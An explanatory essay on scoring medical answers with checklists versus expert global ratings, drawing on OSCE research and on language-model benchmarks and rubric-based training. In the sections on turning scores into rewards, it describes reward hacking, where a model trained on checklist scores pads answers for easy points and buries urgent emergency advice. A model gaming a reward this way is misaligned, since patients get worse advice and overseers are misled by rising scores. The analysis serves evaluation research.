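# Checklists or expert global judgment: how to score and reward medical answers from language models

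## How checklists and global ratings score a medical answer

Language models answer health questions in free text, which is harder to grade than a multiple-choice test because there is no answer key. Someone has to read the reply and turn it into a number, and there are two main ways to do that. With a checklist, which machine-learning researchers call a rubric, the grader marks each criterion on a list as met or not met and adds up the points. With a global rating, an expert considers the whole answer and gives one overall judgment, or a few broad ones, without adding up items.

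Medical schools have used both checklists and global ratings to assess students and doctors since the 1970s. In some of their studies, experienced doctors scored lower than students on checklists but higher on experts' global ratings. Developers of medical language models have since adopted checklists, first to test models and then to train them. Whether the earlier finding should worry these developers is disputed.

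### The clinical examination

The research on human candidates comes mostly from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Before it existed, a student's clinical final usually consisted of one long case and a handful of short ones, so the result could depend on how difficult the patients were and how strict the examiner was. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, calls this the "luck of the draw" and describes how his group in Dundee set out to remove it. His colleague Ronald Harden had published a preliminary version of the new format in 1975. The first examination under the OSCE name took place in June 1977, with 20 stations on three hospital wards, and tested more than 100 final-year students in a morning.

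The format has changed little. Candidates rotate through a circuit of timed stations and do one task at each, such as taking a history, examining a joint, stitching a wound or breaking bad news. Each station lasts 5 to 15 minutes, according to *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (Rangiah, 2026). At many stations the patient is a standardized patient, which *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) defines as a person trained to portray a patient in realistic and repeatable ways. In a high-stakes examination, repeatability matters most. Every candidate should hear the same story from a patient with the same manner, so that differences in scores reflect differences between candidates.

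An examiner, or sometimes the standardized patient, fills in the score sheet. A checklist for a station on the pulse might include feeling it at both wrists and timing it with a watch. A global rating for the same station scores the performance as a whole, for instance on a scale from novice through acceptable to expert. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* describes the usual trade-off, in which checklists add objectivity but often fail to capture why a candidate did badly, while global ratings cover the whole performance but leave room for the examiner's bias.

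Many examinations use both checklists and global ratings. In the borderline regression method, which Rangiah describes, the examiner completes the checklist and then separately records an overall verdict, such as "clearly a family physician" or "borderline". The organizers then fit a line relating the checklist scores to the verdicts and read the pass mark off it, so the examiners' overall judgments determine the checklist score needed to pass.

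Scoring with a checklist also takes judgment. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) had 57 emergency physicians and senior residents complete checklists for the same four filmed exam stations. They compared each observer's checklist with that of a panel that had replayed the films until it agreed on every item. The observers matched the panel on 86% of items overall, but on only about 73% at the vertigo station. Lengthening the checklist from 20 items to 40 made no significant difference.

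Studies like this one measure reliability, which is how consistent scores are across raters and cases. The designers of the OSCE expected examiners to be the main source of inconsistency, and checklists did bring examiners' scores closer together. But Newble (2004) explains in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* that the choice of cases turned out to be a far larger source. How well a doctor handles one problem is a very poor guide to how well they handle another, even a similar one, so an OSCE used alone would have to last about four to eight hours to give dependable scores. Newble's 90-minute version had a reliability of about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, and reached 0.8 only when combined with a written paper.

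Validity is the degree to which scores measure what they are meant to measure. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) argue that validity applies to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. They give the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because PSA levels often rise in men without cancer, leading to needless biopsies. The test is still useful for monitoring cancer after treatment.

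One way to gather evidence of validity is to compare experts with novices, since scores on a measure of clinical competence should rise with competence. The result about experienced doctors was therefore a problem of validity, which agreement between examiners could not fix. A checklist can develop this problem through what Newble calls trivialization. It includes criteria that are easy to define and omits equally important ones that are hard to define, so its scores are consistent but don't reflect how well the candidate did the task.

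### Grading a model's answer

When the candidate is a language model there is usually no station and no actor, only a question and a written reply. Somebody first writes criteria for that one question and attaches points to each. The author may be a physician or another language model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, working from a reference answer, and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge, which is a language model too, then reads the reply against each criterion and returns a verdict of met or not met. The score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the highest sum an answer could reach:

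$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. Some criteria describe mistakes and have negative points, which lower the numerator but leave the denominator unchanged. This scoring is additive, meaning that each criterion counts separately. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a hybrid, closer to a global rating, in which the judge reads the reply alongside the whole list and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

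The best-known test built on the additive formula is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI produced the conversations partly by machine and partly by having people look for questions that models answer badly. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Under the formula in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

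The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns points for explaining why she needs insulin (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing her fear of needles (6), and advising her to consult her healthcare provider about doses (4). It loses points for fabricating clinical information (−8) and for an overly technical explanation (−2). The sample reply meets the first four criteria and avoids both mistakes, so it scores 22/22, or 1.0. Adding one fabricated fact would lower the score to 14/22, or 0.64, which is slightly worse than the 15/22, or 0.68, it would get for omitting the monitoring advice instead.

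Not everyone treats the mistakes in the same way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a version that credits an answer for each error it avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, penalties included. A blank reply to the woman with diabetes would then earn 10 of 32 points, where HealthBench's formula gives it nothing. (The difference did not arise in their own experiments, whose criteria all had positive weights.)

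HealthBench sorts its criteria into five categories: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains completeness as including all essential and relevant information, because even an accurate answer may be inadequate if it omits key steps or risks. Many completeness criteria are presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a question to the user. An answer's coverage is the share of the points it earns.

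Longer answers can cover more. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) notes that HealthBench scores can be sensitive to length and applies a correction introduced with HealthBench Professional, a later companion test. On that test, the correction subtracts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. For the hard subset of the original HealthBench, the report sets the deduction at about 7.8 points.

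The judge's verdicts need checking as well. HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on more than 60,000 examples, so anyone can measure how often a judge agrees with physicians. The choice of judge can change the scores. When Inspect Evals reran the full test with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with the 0.16 OpenAI had reported, while GPT-4o scored 0.32 both times. A narrower version of the test covers only 34 critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed.

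### An invented case

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes and asks what it might be. A physician has written five criteria for the question, worth a total of 25 points. One model only tells him to call emergency services now. Another writes a careful page on everything else but never mentions an ambulance.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
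|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Discusses other possible causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Covers risk factors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives lifestyle advice | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends follow-up | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 25 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The long answer scores higher, even though it could lead to the man's death. A doctor asked for one overall rating would almost certainly rank it below the other answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, meaning that an answer misses a critical criterion but makes up the lost points by meeting easier ones. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the same concern about OSCE checklists for human candidates, who can miss something essential but pick up enough other marks to pass the station.

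The physician who wrote the list could perhaps have chosen better point values, but the emergency instruction would need more than 15 points to put the short answer ahead, and HealthBench's scale stops at 10. Adding a sixth criterion, worth −10, for failing to send the man to emergency care would correct the order. The long answer would drop to 5/25, or 0.20, while the short one would stay at 0.40. So additive scoring can get the order right, provided that whoever writes the list foresees the omission and gives it a large enough penalty.

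A capable model would probably include the emergency instruction somewhere in the long answer, meet all five criteria and score 25/25. The instruction earns its 10 points wherever it appears, because the criterion requires only that it be included. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces a real response of this kind, from a model trained on checklist scores, in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. That may be too late to help a man in the middle of a heart attack, but the delay would not lower the score on these five criteria.

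### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out, and a number called the reward determines which of them it becomes more likely to do again. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from checking the final answer or running the code. Medical advice has no such check, so the checklist score is used as the reward instead, which is called a checklist reward. Gunjal and colleagues had the model they were training write 16 answers to each question. The judge scored all 16, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization then adjusted the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable and answers like the lower-scoring ones less so. Mahmoud and colleagues call the reward a proxy because no step measures whether an answer would help a patient. Training pushes the model to pass the checklist as the judge applies it, which leads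 to good advice only to the extent that high-scoring answers are also good advice.

A model trained on a score tends towards the cheapest points in it, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the reason. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $j$. If all the weights are positive, the average reward is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

and a given rise in $p_j$ is worth the same amount however hard it was to bring about. In the chest-pain case, imagine a model that recognizes the emergency 60% of the time and never gives lifestyle advice. Getting it to recognize the emergency 70% of the time would take better clinical reasoning and would add 0.04 to its average reward. A stock paragraph on diet and smoking at the end of every answer would add 0.12. This is an argument about what the reward favours, and it does not prove that any particular training run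 will go that way. When a run does, and the score climbs while the answers stay the same or get worse, researchers speak of reward hacking.

Human candidates respond to checklists similarly. Newble warned that students who obtain the checklists will inevitably use them to guide their learning, and that a badly built list may lead them to practise the wrong approach to gain marks. But a student meets only a few dozen exam stations and also learns from teachers, while Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set alone has about 20,000 questions, each with its own checklist.

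People who accept this arithmetic still draw different conclusions from it. Advocates of expert global judgment say clinical skill is largely the ability to choose what matters for a particular patient and leave out the rest, which a reader can judge only from the whole answer. Defenders of checklists say explicit criteria are more consistent and easier to inspect than an overall impression, and that a bad ranking is a reason to write better criteria. A third group would keep the criteria but redesign the checklist around the most important decisions, so that an answer that misses the critical one can't make up the points on other items.

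## The case for expert global judgment

Advocates of global judgment object that a checklist gives points for steps taken but none for sensibly skipping one. It therefore measures thoroughness, and students are often more thorough than their teachers. The best-known evidence for this view is a small experiment from Ontario.

### Doctors and students in the same interviews

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 family practice residents (qualified doctors still in training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each candidate interviewed two standardized patients with psychiatric problems, for 15 minutes each. An examiner scored every interview on a binary checklist and gave it a global rating. The candidates had to name a diagnosis two minutes into each interview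 and again at the end.

The physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. Judged by the checklist alone, doctors would seem to get worse at interviewing as they gain experience.

Whether this reversal discredits the checklist depends on what makes a score valid, which specialists in testing have disputed. *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020) describes a disagreement from the early 1980s between Lee Cronbach and Robert Ebel. Cronbach held that a test is valid only if its scores behave as the theory of the ability predicts, so a reversal like this one would count against the checklist. Ebel thought that the people who write an educational test build validity into it by choosing and wording its items carefully, so that each item means something in itself. The argument for global judgment needs Cronbach's view, because a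 follower of Ebel could find every item on the checklist worth asking about and conclude that the physicians had simply left things out.

The diagnostic results are inconclusive. All three groups were more accurate at the end of the interview than at two minutes, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The physicians therefore skipped checklist items without visibly harming their diagnoses, which is consistent with the case for global judgment. But they were not measurably better at diagnosis than the clerks, and the claim that they interviewed better rests on the examiners' ratings. Those examiners could presumably tell students from mid-career doctors, and seniority might raise a global rating more easily than a checklist score.

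Two cases are also very few, because performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next. Later attempts to reproduce the reversal have had mixed results.

### An earlier reversal on paper

Written tests had the same problem before the OSCE existed. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019), in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, describe the patient management problem, a paper simulation that medical educators began using in the 1960s. The candidate read a patient's first complaint and then chose, step by step, what to ask, examine or order. Every action earned or lost credit, and examiners took the total as a measure of clinical reasoning.

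Schuwirth and van der Vleuten report that candidates of intermediate expertise outscored experts on these tests. The scoring rewarded candidates for collecting information thoroughly, and experts needed less information to reach an answer. Nobody was watching the candidates, so the experts' low scores came only from their choices and how the scoring key valued them.

A second problem with the keys was that the experts asked to assign the credits disagreed about how much each decision was worth and even about the best route through the case. If there are several good ways to handle a patient, competent doctors will lose marks under a fixed key for choosing a different one from its author. Scores on one problem also correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2 with scores on another. This is the same dependence on the choice of cases that Newble described in the OSCE, and it doesn't particularly support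 global judgment.

### How experts reach a diagnosis

The usual explanation for the experts' low scores comes from research on how doctors think. In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed clinicians and students with standardized patients. The Michigan group asked them to think aloud, while the McMaster group played back a videotape of the interview and asked what they had been thinking. According to Norman's review, *Research in clinical reasoning* (2005), the clinicians had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes and spent the rest of the interview gathering information to confirm or rule them out.

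Like the experts, the students worked from early hypotheses rather than collecting facts blindly. The experts' hypotheses were better, but they didn't have more of them or form them sooner. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted whether the final diagnosis was right.

In *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, Schmidt and Mamede (2020) discuss where the better hypotheses might come from. One proposal is that doctors store diseases in memory as illness scripts, mental scenarios that link the conditions under which a disease emerges with its course, signs and symptoms, and management options. A few features of the patient activate a script, and the doctor then checks whether the rest of the script fits the patient. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, experts' stronger hypotheses make this checking more efficient.

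An invented case shows how additive scoring overlooks that efficiency. A woman says that she has been low and exhausted for two months. Suppose that her doctor has narrowed the possibilities to depression and bipolar disorder and considers them equally likely. In information theory, the uncertainty between two equally likely options is 1 bit. The doctor asks whether she has ever gone for days on very little sleep and still felt full of energy, and her answer makes one of the diagnoses 95% likely. The remaining uncertainty is

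$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

The question about sleep has removed 0.71 bits of uncertainty. All the other questions that could help tell the two diagnoses apart can together remove at most 0.29 bits on average. The sleep question is a discriminating item, one that helps separate competing diagnoses, but a checklist with one point per question would give it the same credit as each of the others. Whoever writes a checklist fixes the points in advance, but the value of a question depends on what the doctor already knows when asking it.

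This calculation covers only diagnosis. The doctor should ask the woman about suicidal thoughts whichever disorder she has, so a checklist should give points for doing so. Some items that seem unnecessary for diagnosis are there for safety.

Norman makes a similar point about thoroughness by comparing medicine with chess. Chess experts who see a typical mid-game position for five seconds can recall where about 80% of the pieces stood. Researchers expected expert doctors to have the same advantage in remembering patients' details, but mostly didn't find it. According to Norman, this is because a chess player must keep track of every piece, while a doctor gains little from gathering and remembering large amounts of data about a patient. He concludes that in medicine "thoroughness is a poor index of expertise". Kidney medicine may be an exception, because part of the skill is interpreting many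 related laboratory results. Some studies in that field found that experts remembered more of the numbers.

In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) used videotapes of interviews by the 42 clerks, residents and physicians to test whether experts interview more selectively. They coded each utterance by type, such as question, empathic comment, information for the patient or summary, and plotted the utterances over time. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the physicians said. All the groups changed the topic often, and they differed significantly only in their use of summary statements.

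These figures don't fit the idea that experts ask only a few well-aimed questions. Every group averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, so the physicians must have asked more than 60 questions in a typical 15-minute interview. They may still have asked better ones. The researchers sorted the utterances by type, which would not show whether a question about sleep was routine or was meant to test a particular diagnosis.

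Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns of expertise were subtle and "not amenable to counting and classification". Advocates of global judgment can cite this as support, since examiners rated the physicians higher even though the groups barely differed in a count of every utterance. But the examiners may have been responding to something other than skill. The researchers wanted to keep the checklist and use other measures alongside it, with credit for the summaries, empathic comments and information that took up a third of the experts' interviews.

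### Reliability without a checklist

Global ratings could replace checklists only if they were also reasonably consistent. The two are hard to compare when the same examiner completes a checklist and then gives a global rating, because filling in the checklist may be what makes the rating consistent.

Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, avoided this by separating the two methods. They put 96 medical students through the same eight stations. Examiners assessed 39 of the students with detailed checklists and the other 57 with only a single global rating at each station. The two methods were equally reliable, both between raters and between stations, and their scores correlated to a similar degree with a multiple-choice test.

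So the examiners were no less consistent without a checklist. But the study can't show that their ratings were more valid, because all the candidates were finishing their pre-clinical studies and there were no experienced doctors to compare them with. Cunnington and colleagues suggested that global ratings might be more valid, but they based this on a discussion of validity, not on a comparison of their own.

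Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested a group with a wider range of experience, 53 general surgery residents who were one to six years into their training. The test had eight 15-minute stations with bench models of operations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating. Reliability across stations was .79 for the checklists, .89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and .85 for the global ratings given alone.

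The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test, gives an idea of what these differences are worth. To raise reliability from $r$ to $r^*$, the organizers would have to lengthen the test by a factor of

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

Raising the checklists' consistency from .79 to .85 would take about 1.5 times as many stations, and raising it to .89 would take about 2.15 times as many. By this estimate, the checklists would have needed roughly 12 to 17 stations, and at least three hours of testing instead of two, to match the consistency that the global ratings reached with eight.

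The global ratings also matched the residents' experience more closely. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The two sets of global ratings together explained 73%, which was not significantly more than either set alone. Filling in the checklist first had therefore not noticeably improved the surgeons' judgment.

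Regehr and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of how the operations had turned out. This partly answers the worry about seniority, because those evaluations were of the finished work, not the manner of the person operating.

But the surgical checklists did not put the residents in the wrong order. They explained 58% of the variance in training, so they tracked experience fairly well. The study therefore supports a more modest claim than the psychiatric interviews do, which is that checklists detect differences in expertise less sharply than experts do. It also tested technical skill at an operating bench, which is quite different from talking to a patient.

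### Judgment before and after the performance

Schuwirth and van der Vleuten argue that all assessment involves judgment. Even for a multiple-choice test, somebody has to decide which topics matter, how to word the questions and where to set the pass mark. Checklists, which their supporters often describe as objective, also depend on judgment. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, the doctors who devise them often disagree about what to include and how much weight each item should have.

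According to this argument, the doctors who write a checklist decide what matters before the candidate has met the patient, whereas a global rater decides after seeing what the candidate did. The same difference applies to language models, where a physician who reads a finished answer about chest pain can consider how late the advice to call an ambulance comes.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth share Newble's worry about trivialization for complex abilities such as communication, collaboration and professionalism. They distinguish clinical reasoning from the decisions it leads to. A decision usually has one or a few defensible answers, so a structured test can assess it. Reasoning can follow several good paths depending on the situation, and they think judging it requires a person present to observe it. This distinction is a problem for anyone who wants to replace checklists altogether, because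 checklists remain legitimate wherever the correct action is clear.

Expert judgment is now well regarded in medical education. *The power of subjectivity in the assessment of medical trainees* argues that workplace ratings are inherently subjective because they rest on observers' expert judgment, and that measures of objectivity such as reliability have repeatedly been disappointing. Schumacher (2025) describes valuing such judgments as an accepted part of best practice but doubts that everyone agrees.

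When McMaster University started its problem-based medical course, in which students learn by working through cases in small groups, it at first assessed students only through their tutors' judgments. The school later added standardized tests, partly because the tutors' evaluations did not predict how students would do in the licensing examination. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth leave open whether the problem was the school's confidence in self-directed learning or an immature way of using human judgment.

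Advocates of expert judgment today ask for more than a tutor's opinion. In their history of assessment, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten argue that judging someone's competence requires many observations, for the same reason that an OSCE needs many stations. They also think assessors need training in what to look for and where to set the standard. Defenders of checklists are much less accepting of disagreement between well-trained assessors, but Schuwirth and van der Vleuten consider some of it useful, since different experts may be noticing different parts of a complicated performance.

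Some evidence also supports Newble's warning that students prepare for the checklist. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* cites work by McIlroy and colleagues, who found that students expecting a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on a few broad ratings. A checklist encourages a thorough consultation, while broad ratings may encourage a more focused one. However, checklist scores and broad ratings correlated strongly in the article's own data from three examinations, so the choice of method may make little difference to how most candidates rank.

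### Knowledge that is hard to write down

A better checklist, written by people who had thought harder about expertise, might answer the objections so far. Some advocates go further and argue that no list could be complete, because experts know more than they can say. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can explain why, and a reader may find an answer badly judged for the patient without being able to name the criterion it fails.

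An experiment in Norman's review shows that judgment can draw on details nobody would write down. Residents learned to read heart tracings from a series of examples. For half of them, one example was a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker. The other half saw the heart attack in an 80-year-old woman. In the test, everyone saw an ambiguous tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a different condition. Residents who had learned from the woman's case diagnosed it correctly 46% of the time, compared with only 23% for those who had learned from the banker's.

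A patient's occupation was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and presumably none of the residents would have listed it as a criterion. Norman infers that they were unknowingly matching the new patient to an old one. Such matching often helps. In dermatology, similarity to an earlier case raised residents' accuracy by about 40%. But with the heart tracings it halved accuracy, so a judgment that can't be put into words can still be wrong.

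In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's judgment falls outside written criteria. They studied mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humor. They did not study medicine, although an appendix cites the examination studies by Hodges and Regehr. Their data were 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, drawn from choices people had already made, such as which papers to award prizes, which code changes to accept and which stories to vote for.

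The researchers trained models to predict these choices from different kinds of information. One had only the results of automated checks, such as whether a code change passes its tests. Another also had a language model's verdicts on a checklist of written criteria. A third, the full model, read the text itself and learned directly from the choices. Spangher and colleagues use the term "articulability gap" for the difference between the full model and the one with written criteria.

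They measured accuracy with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly picked chosen text above a randomly picked unchosen one. Guessing gives 0.5. If $A$ is the AUC of the model with written criteria and $F$ is that of the full model, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

$$\frac{A - 0.5}{F - 0.5}$$

For readers' votes on short stories, $A$ was .665 and $F$ was .792, so written criteria captured about 57%. By field, the share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and academic peer review.

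Spangher and colleagues tested whether better criteria would close the gap. They searched for criteria with four automated methods, then used capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't caught, to estimate the value of the criteria they had missed. They also improved the judge's instructions and tried several ways of combining its verdicts, including ones that allow for interactions between criteria. None of this closed the gap. A typical medical checklist is more limited than these models, because its author sets the points by hand and the score is their sum.

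The gap had a practical effect in a test where the full model and the model with written criteria each predicted which paper in a group would be cited most. When they disagreed and one of them was right, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. The researchers also found that the more weight a model gave to stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost, while the reverse did not happen. An advocate of global judgment would expect a similar loss in a medical model trained on checklist scores.

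But the results support *expert* judgment less than they first appear to, because written criteria captured the most where experts had picked the best works from a pool and the least where large numbers of people had voted. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. There was no gap between what the criteria captured and what could be predicted for editors' best-of lists of stories, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people taking part in a judgment. If a few senior physicians choosing the best answer resemble a prize committee more than a crowd, their preferences may be among the easier ones to write down.

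Spangher and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge. They point out that what counts as articulable depends on how well the judge can apply a criterion. A model that learns from people's choices will also learn their prejudices along with their insight. In medicine, the preferred answer and the correct one can differ, since a patient might prefer a reassuring answer to one that sends them to hospital.

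Something like global judgment is already commonly used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. If experienced doctors made the comparisons, this would be the closest equivalent to expert global ratings at the scale training requires. Asking a language model for one overall score, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their hybrid method, is cheaper, but no expert judges the answer. Regehr and colleagues recommended global ratings only if experts give them, and neither their study nor the work on psychiatric interviews tested machine raters.

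## The case for checklists

Defenders of checklists can accept that experienced doctors sometimes lose points for sensible omissions and still doubt that an overall judgment would be fairer. Global ratings were as reliable as checklists in some examinations, where examiners watched candidates do the same tasks. A doctor comparing two long chatbot answers is in a weaker position because she may have little time and no agreed standard, and the answers may differ in polish as much as in medical quality.

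### What sways an overall judgment

Experts often disagree about how good the same piece of clinical writing is. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes IDEA, a tool for rating the reasoning in clinical notes. Its intraclass correlations, which estimate the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between notes, were 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. So between a third and a half of the variation came from the raters and chance.

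A redesigned version of the tool reached 0.84. If the earlier figures are for a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the original tool would have needed three to five raters per note to match that. Different studies tested the two versions, so the redesign may not explain the whole improvement. But the figures are consistent with experts disagreeing less when they are told explicitly what to look for.

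Raters can also agree for bad reasons. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when army officers rated their men separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the scores were more closely correlated than the qualities plausibly could be. Officers who had a good general impression of a man rated him higher on everything, an effect Thorndike called a halo. A chatbot's answer can make a good general impression by being fluent and neatly laid out, and a doctor who gives it one overall score can't easily separate that impression from the medical content. With a checklist, the judge at least scores the correct dose as a separate item, although the general impression may still affect each item if the judge answers them all in one sitting.

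*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected overall judgments of this kind. On its website, 357 clinicians entered their own medical questions, read answers from two randomly chosen models and said which they preferred. Over 1,571 comparisons, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Bold type raised an answer's chances of being preferred, and bulleted lists lowered them. The clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their choices. About a third cited depth and detail, while only about a fifth cited accuracy.

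It is less clear that clinicians preferred answers because of their length. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for formatting and each chatbot's overall strength, length no longer had a significant effect. The estimate was still positive (0.118, 95% interval −0.073 to 0.322), so a modest effect remains possible. The adjustment could also hide part of the effect. If clinicians like a chatbot partly because its answers are long, the adjustment counts that preference as part of the chatbot's overall strength.

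The clinicians' speed is a better reason for doubt. They took a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair of answers. Two answers of typical length total roughly 8,000 characters, or more than 1,300 words, which most people would need about five minutes to read. Unless they were reading while the text was still appearing, many of the clinicians must have skimmed, and skimming shows whether an answer is detailed more readily than whether it is correct. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that clinicians may too often prefer answers that are wrong but persuasive.

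If so, graders giving global ratings instead of using checklists might still reward answers for looking thorough, whereas a checklist at least requires the points to be there. MedArena can't settle this, because its users were asking for themselves and may have had good reasons to want detail. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons they gave for their preferences concerned presentation and clarity. Each clinician also judged answers to their own questions, so the data don't show how often two clinicians would have chosen the same answer.

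Recent tests found little sign that language models favour long answers when they act as judges, though they too have had a reputation for it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of answers to general questions. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every model. The order of the answers swayed some judges much more. The worst, Qwen 3 8B, departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that marks one answer at a time avoids this problem, whether it uses a checklist or gives a single score.

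Length may do more harm when developers train a reward model on people's choices. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models tend to pick up superficial patterns, including the length and formatting quirks of the preferred answers and the annotators' biases.

### Judging the parts and adding them up

An expert who judges every part of an answer correctly still has to combine those judgments into a verdict. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts making predictions about people should combine the evidence in their heads or leave that step to a fixed formula. He found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. In all but one, the formula predicted at least as well as the experts.

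Grove, Zald and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Formulas clearly outperformed clinicians in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of comparison. Clinicians clearly outperformed formulas in at most about one in six.

Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reports that an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon correlated at only .19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and college quality correlated at .48 with those later ratings.

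Dawes also describes a medical study by Hillel Einhorn that used something close to a checklist. Three doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored a series of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the same doctors' feature scores did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed relevant features but failed to combine them well.

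Part of the explanation is that people weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next, while a formula does not. Equal weights work because, when the items on a list tend to go together, most sets of positive weights produce nearly the same ranking. The five criteria in the chest-pain example were worth 10, 5, 4, 3 and 3 points. If answers varied equally on all five and every pair of criteria correlated at 0.5, the weighted score would correlate at 0.98 with a plain count of the criteria met. This helps answer the complaint that physicians can't agree on how many points an item deserves, because their disagreement may barely affect the ranking.

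In the chest-pain example, the items were not met or missed together. The long answer met the four minor criteria but missed the critical one, and in such cases the result depends on the weights. The method also works best when more of each item is better regardless of the others, as Dawes recognized. Higher test scores count in any applicant's favor, but lifestyle advice that may help a man with mild indigestion gets in the way when a man is having a heart attack.

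Meehl allowed another exception, in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week, but it would be foolish to trust that prediction after learning that he has just broken his leg. Likewise, a doctor reading an answer may find a dangerous sentence that the checklist's writers did not anticipate.

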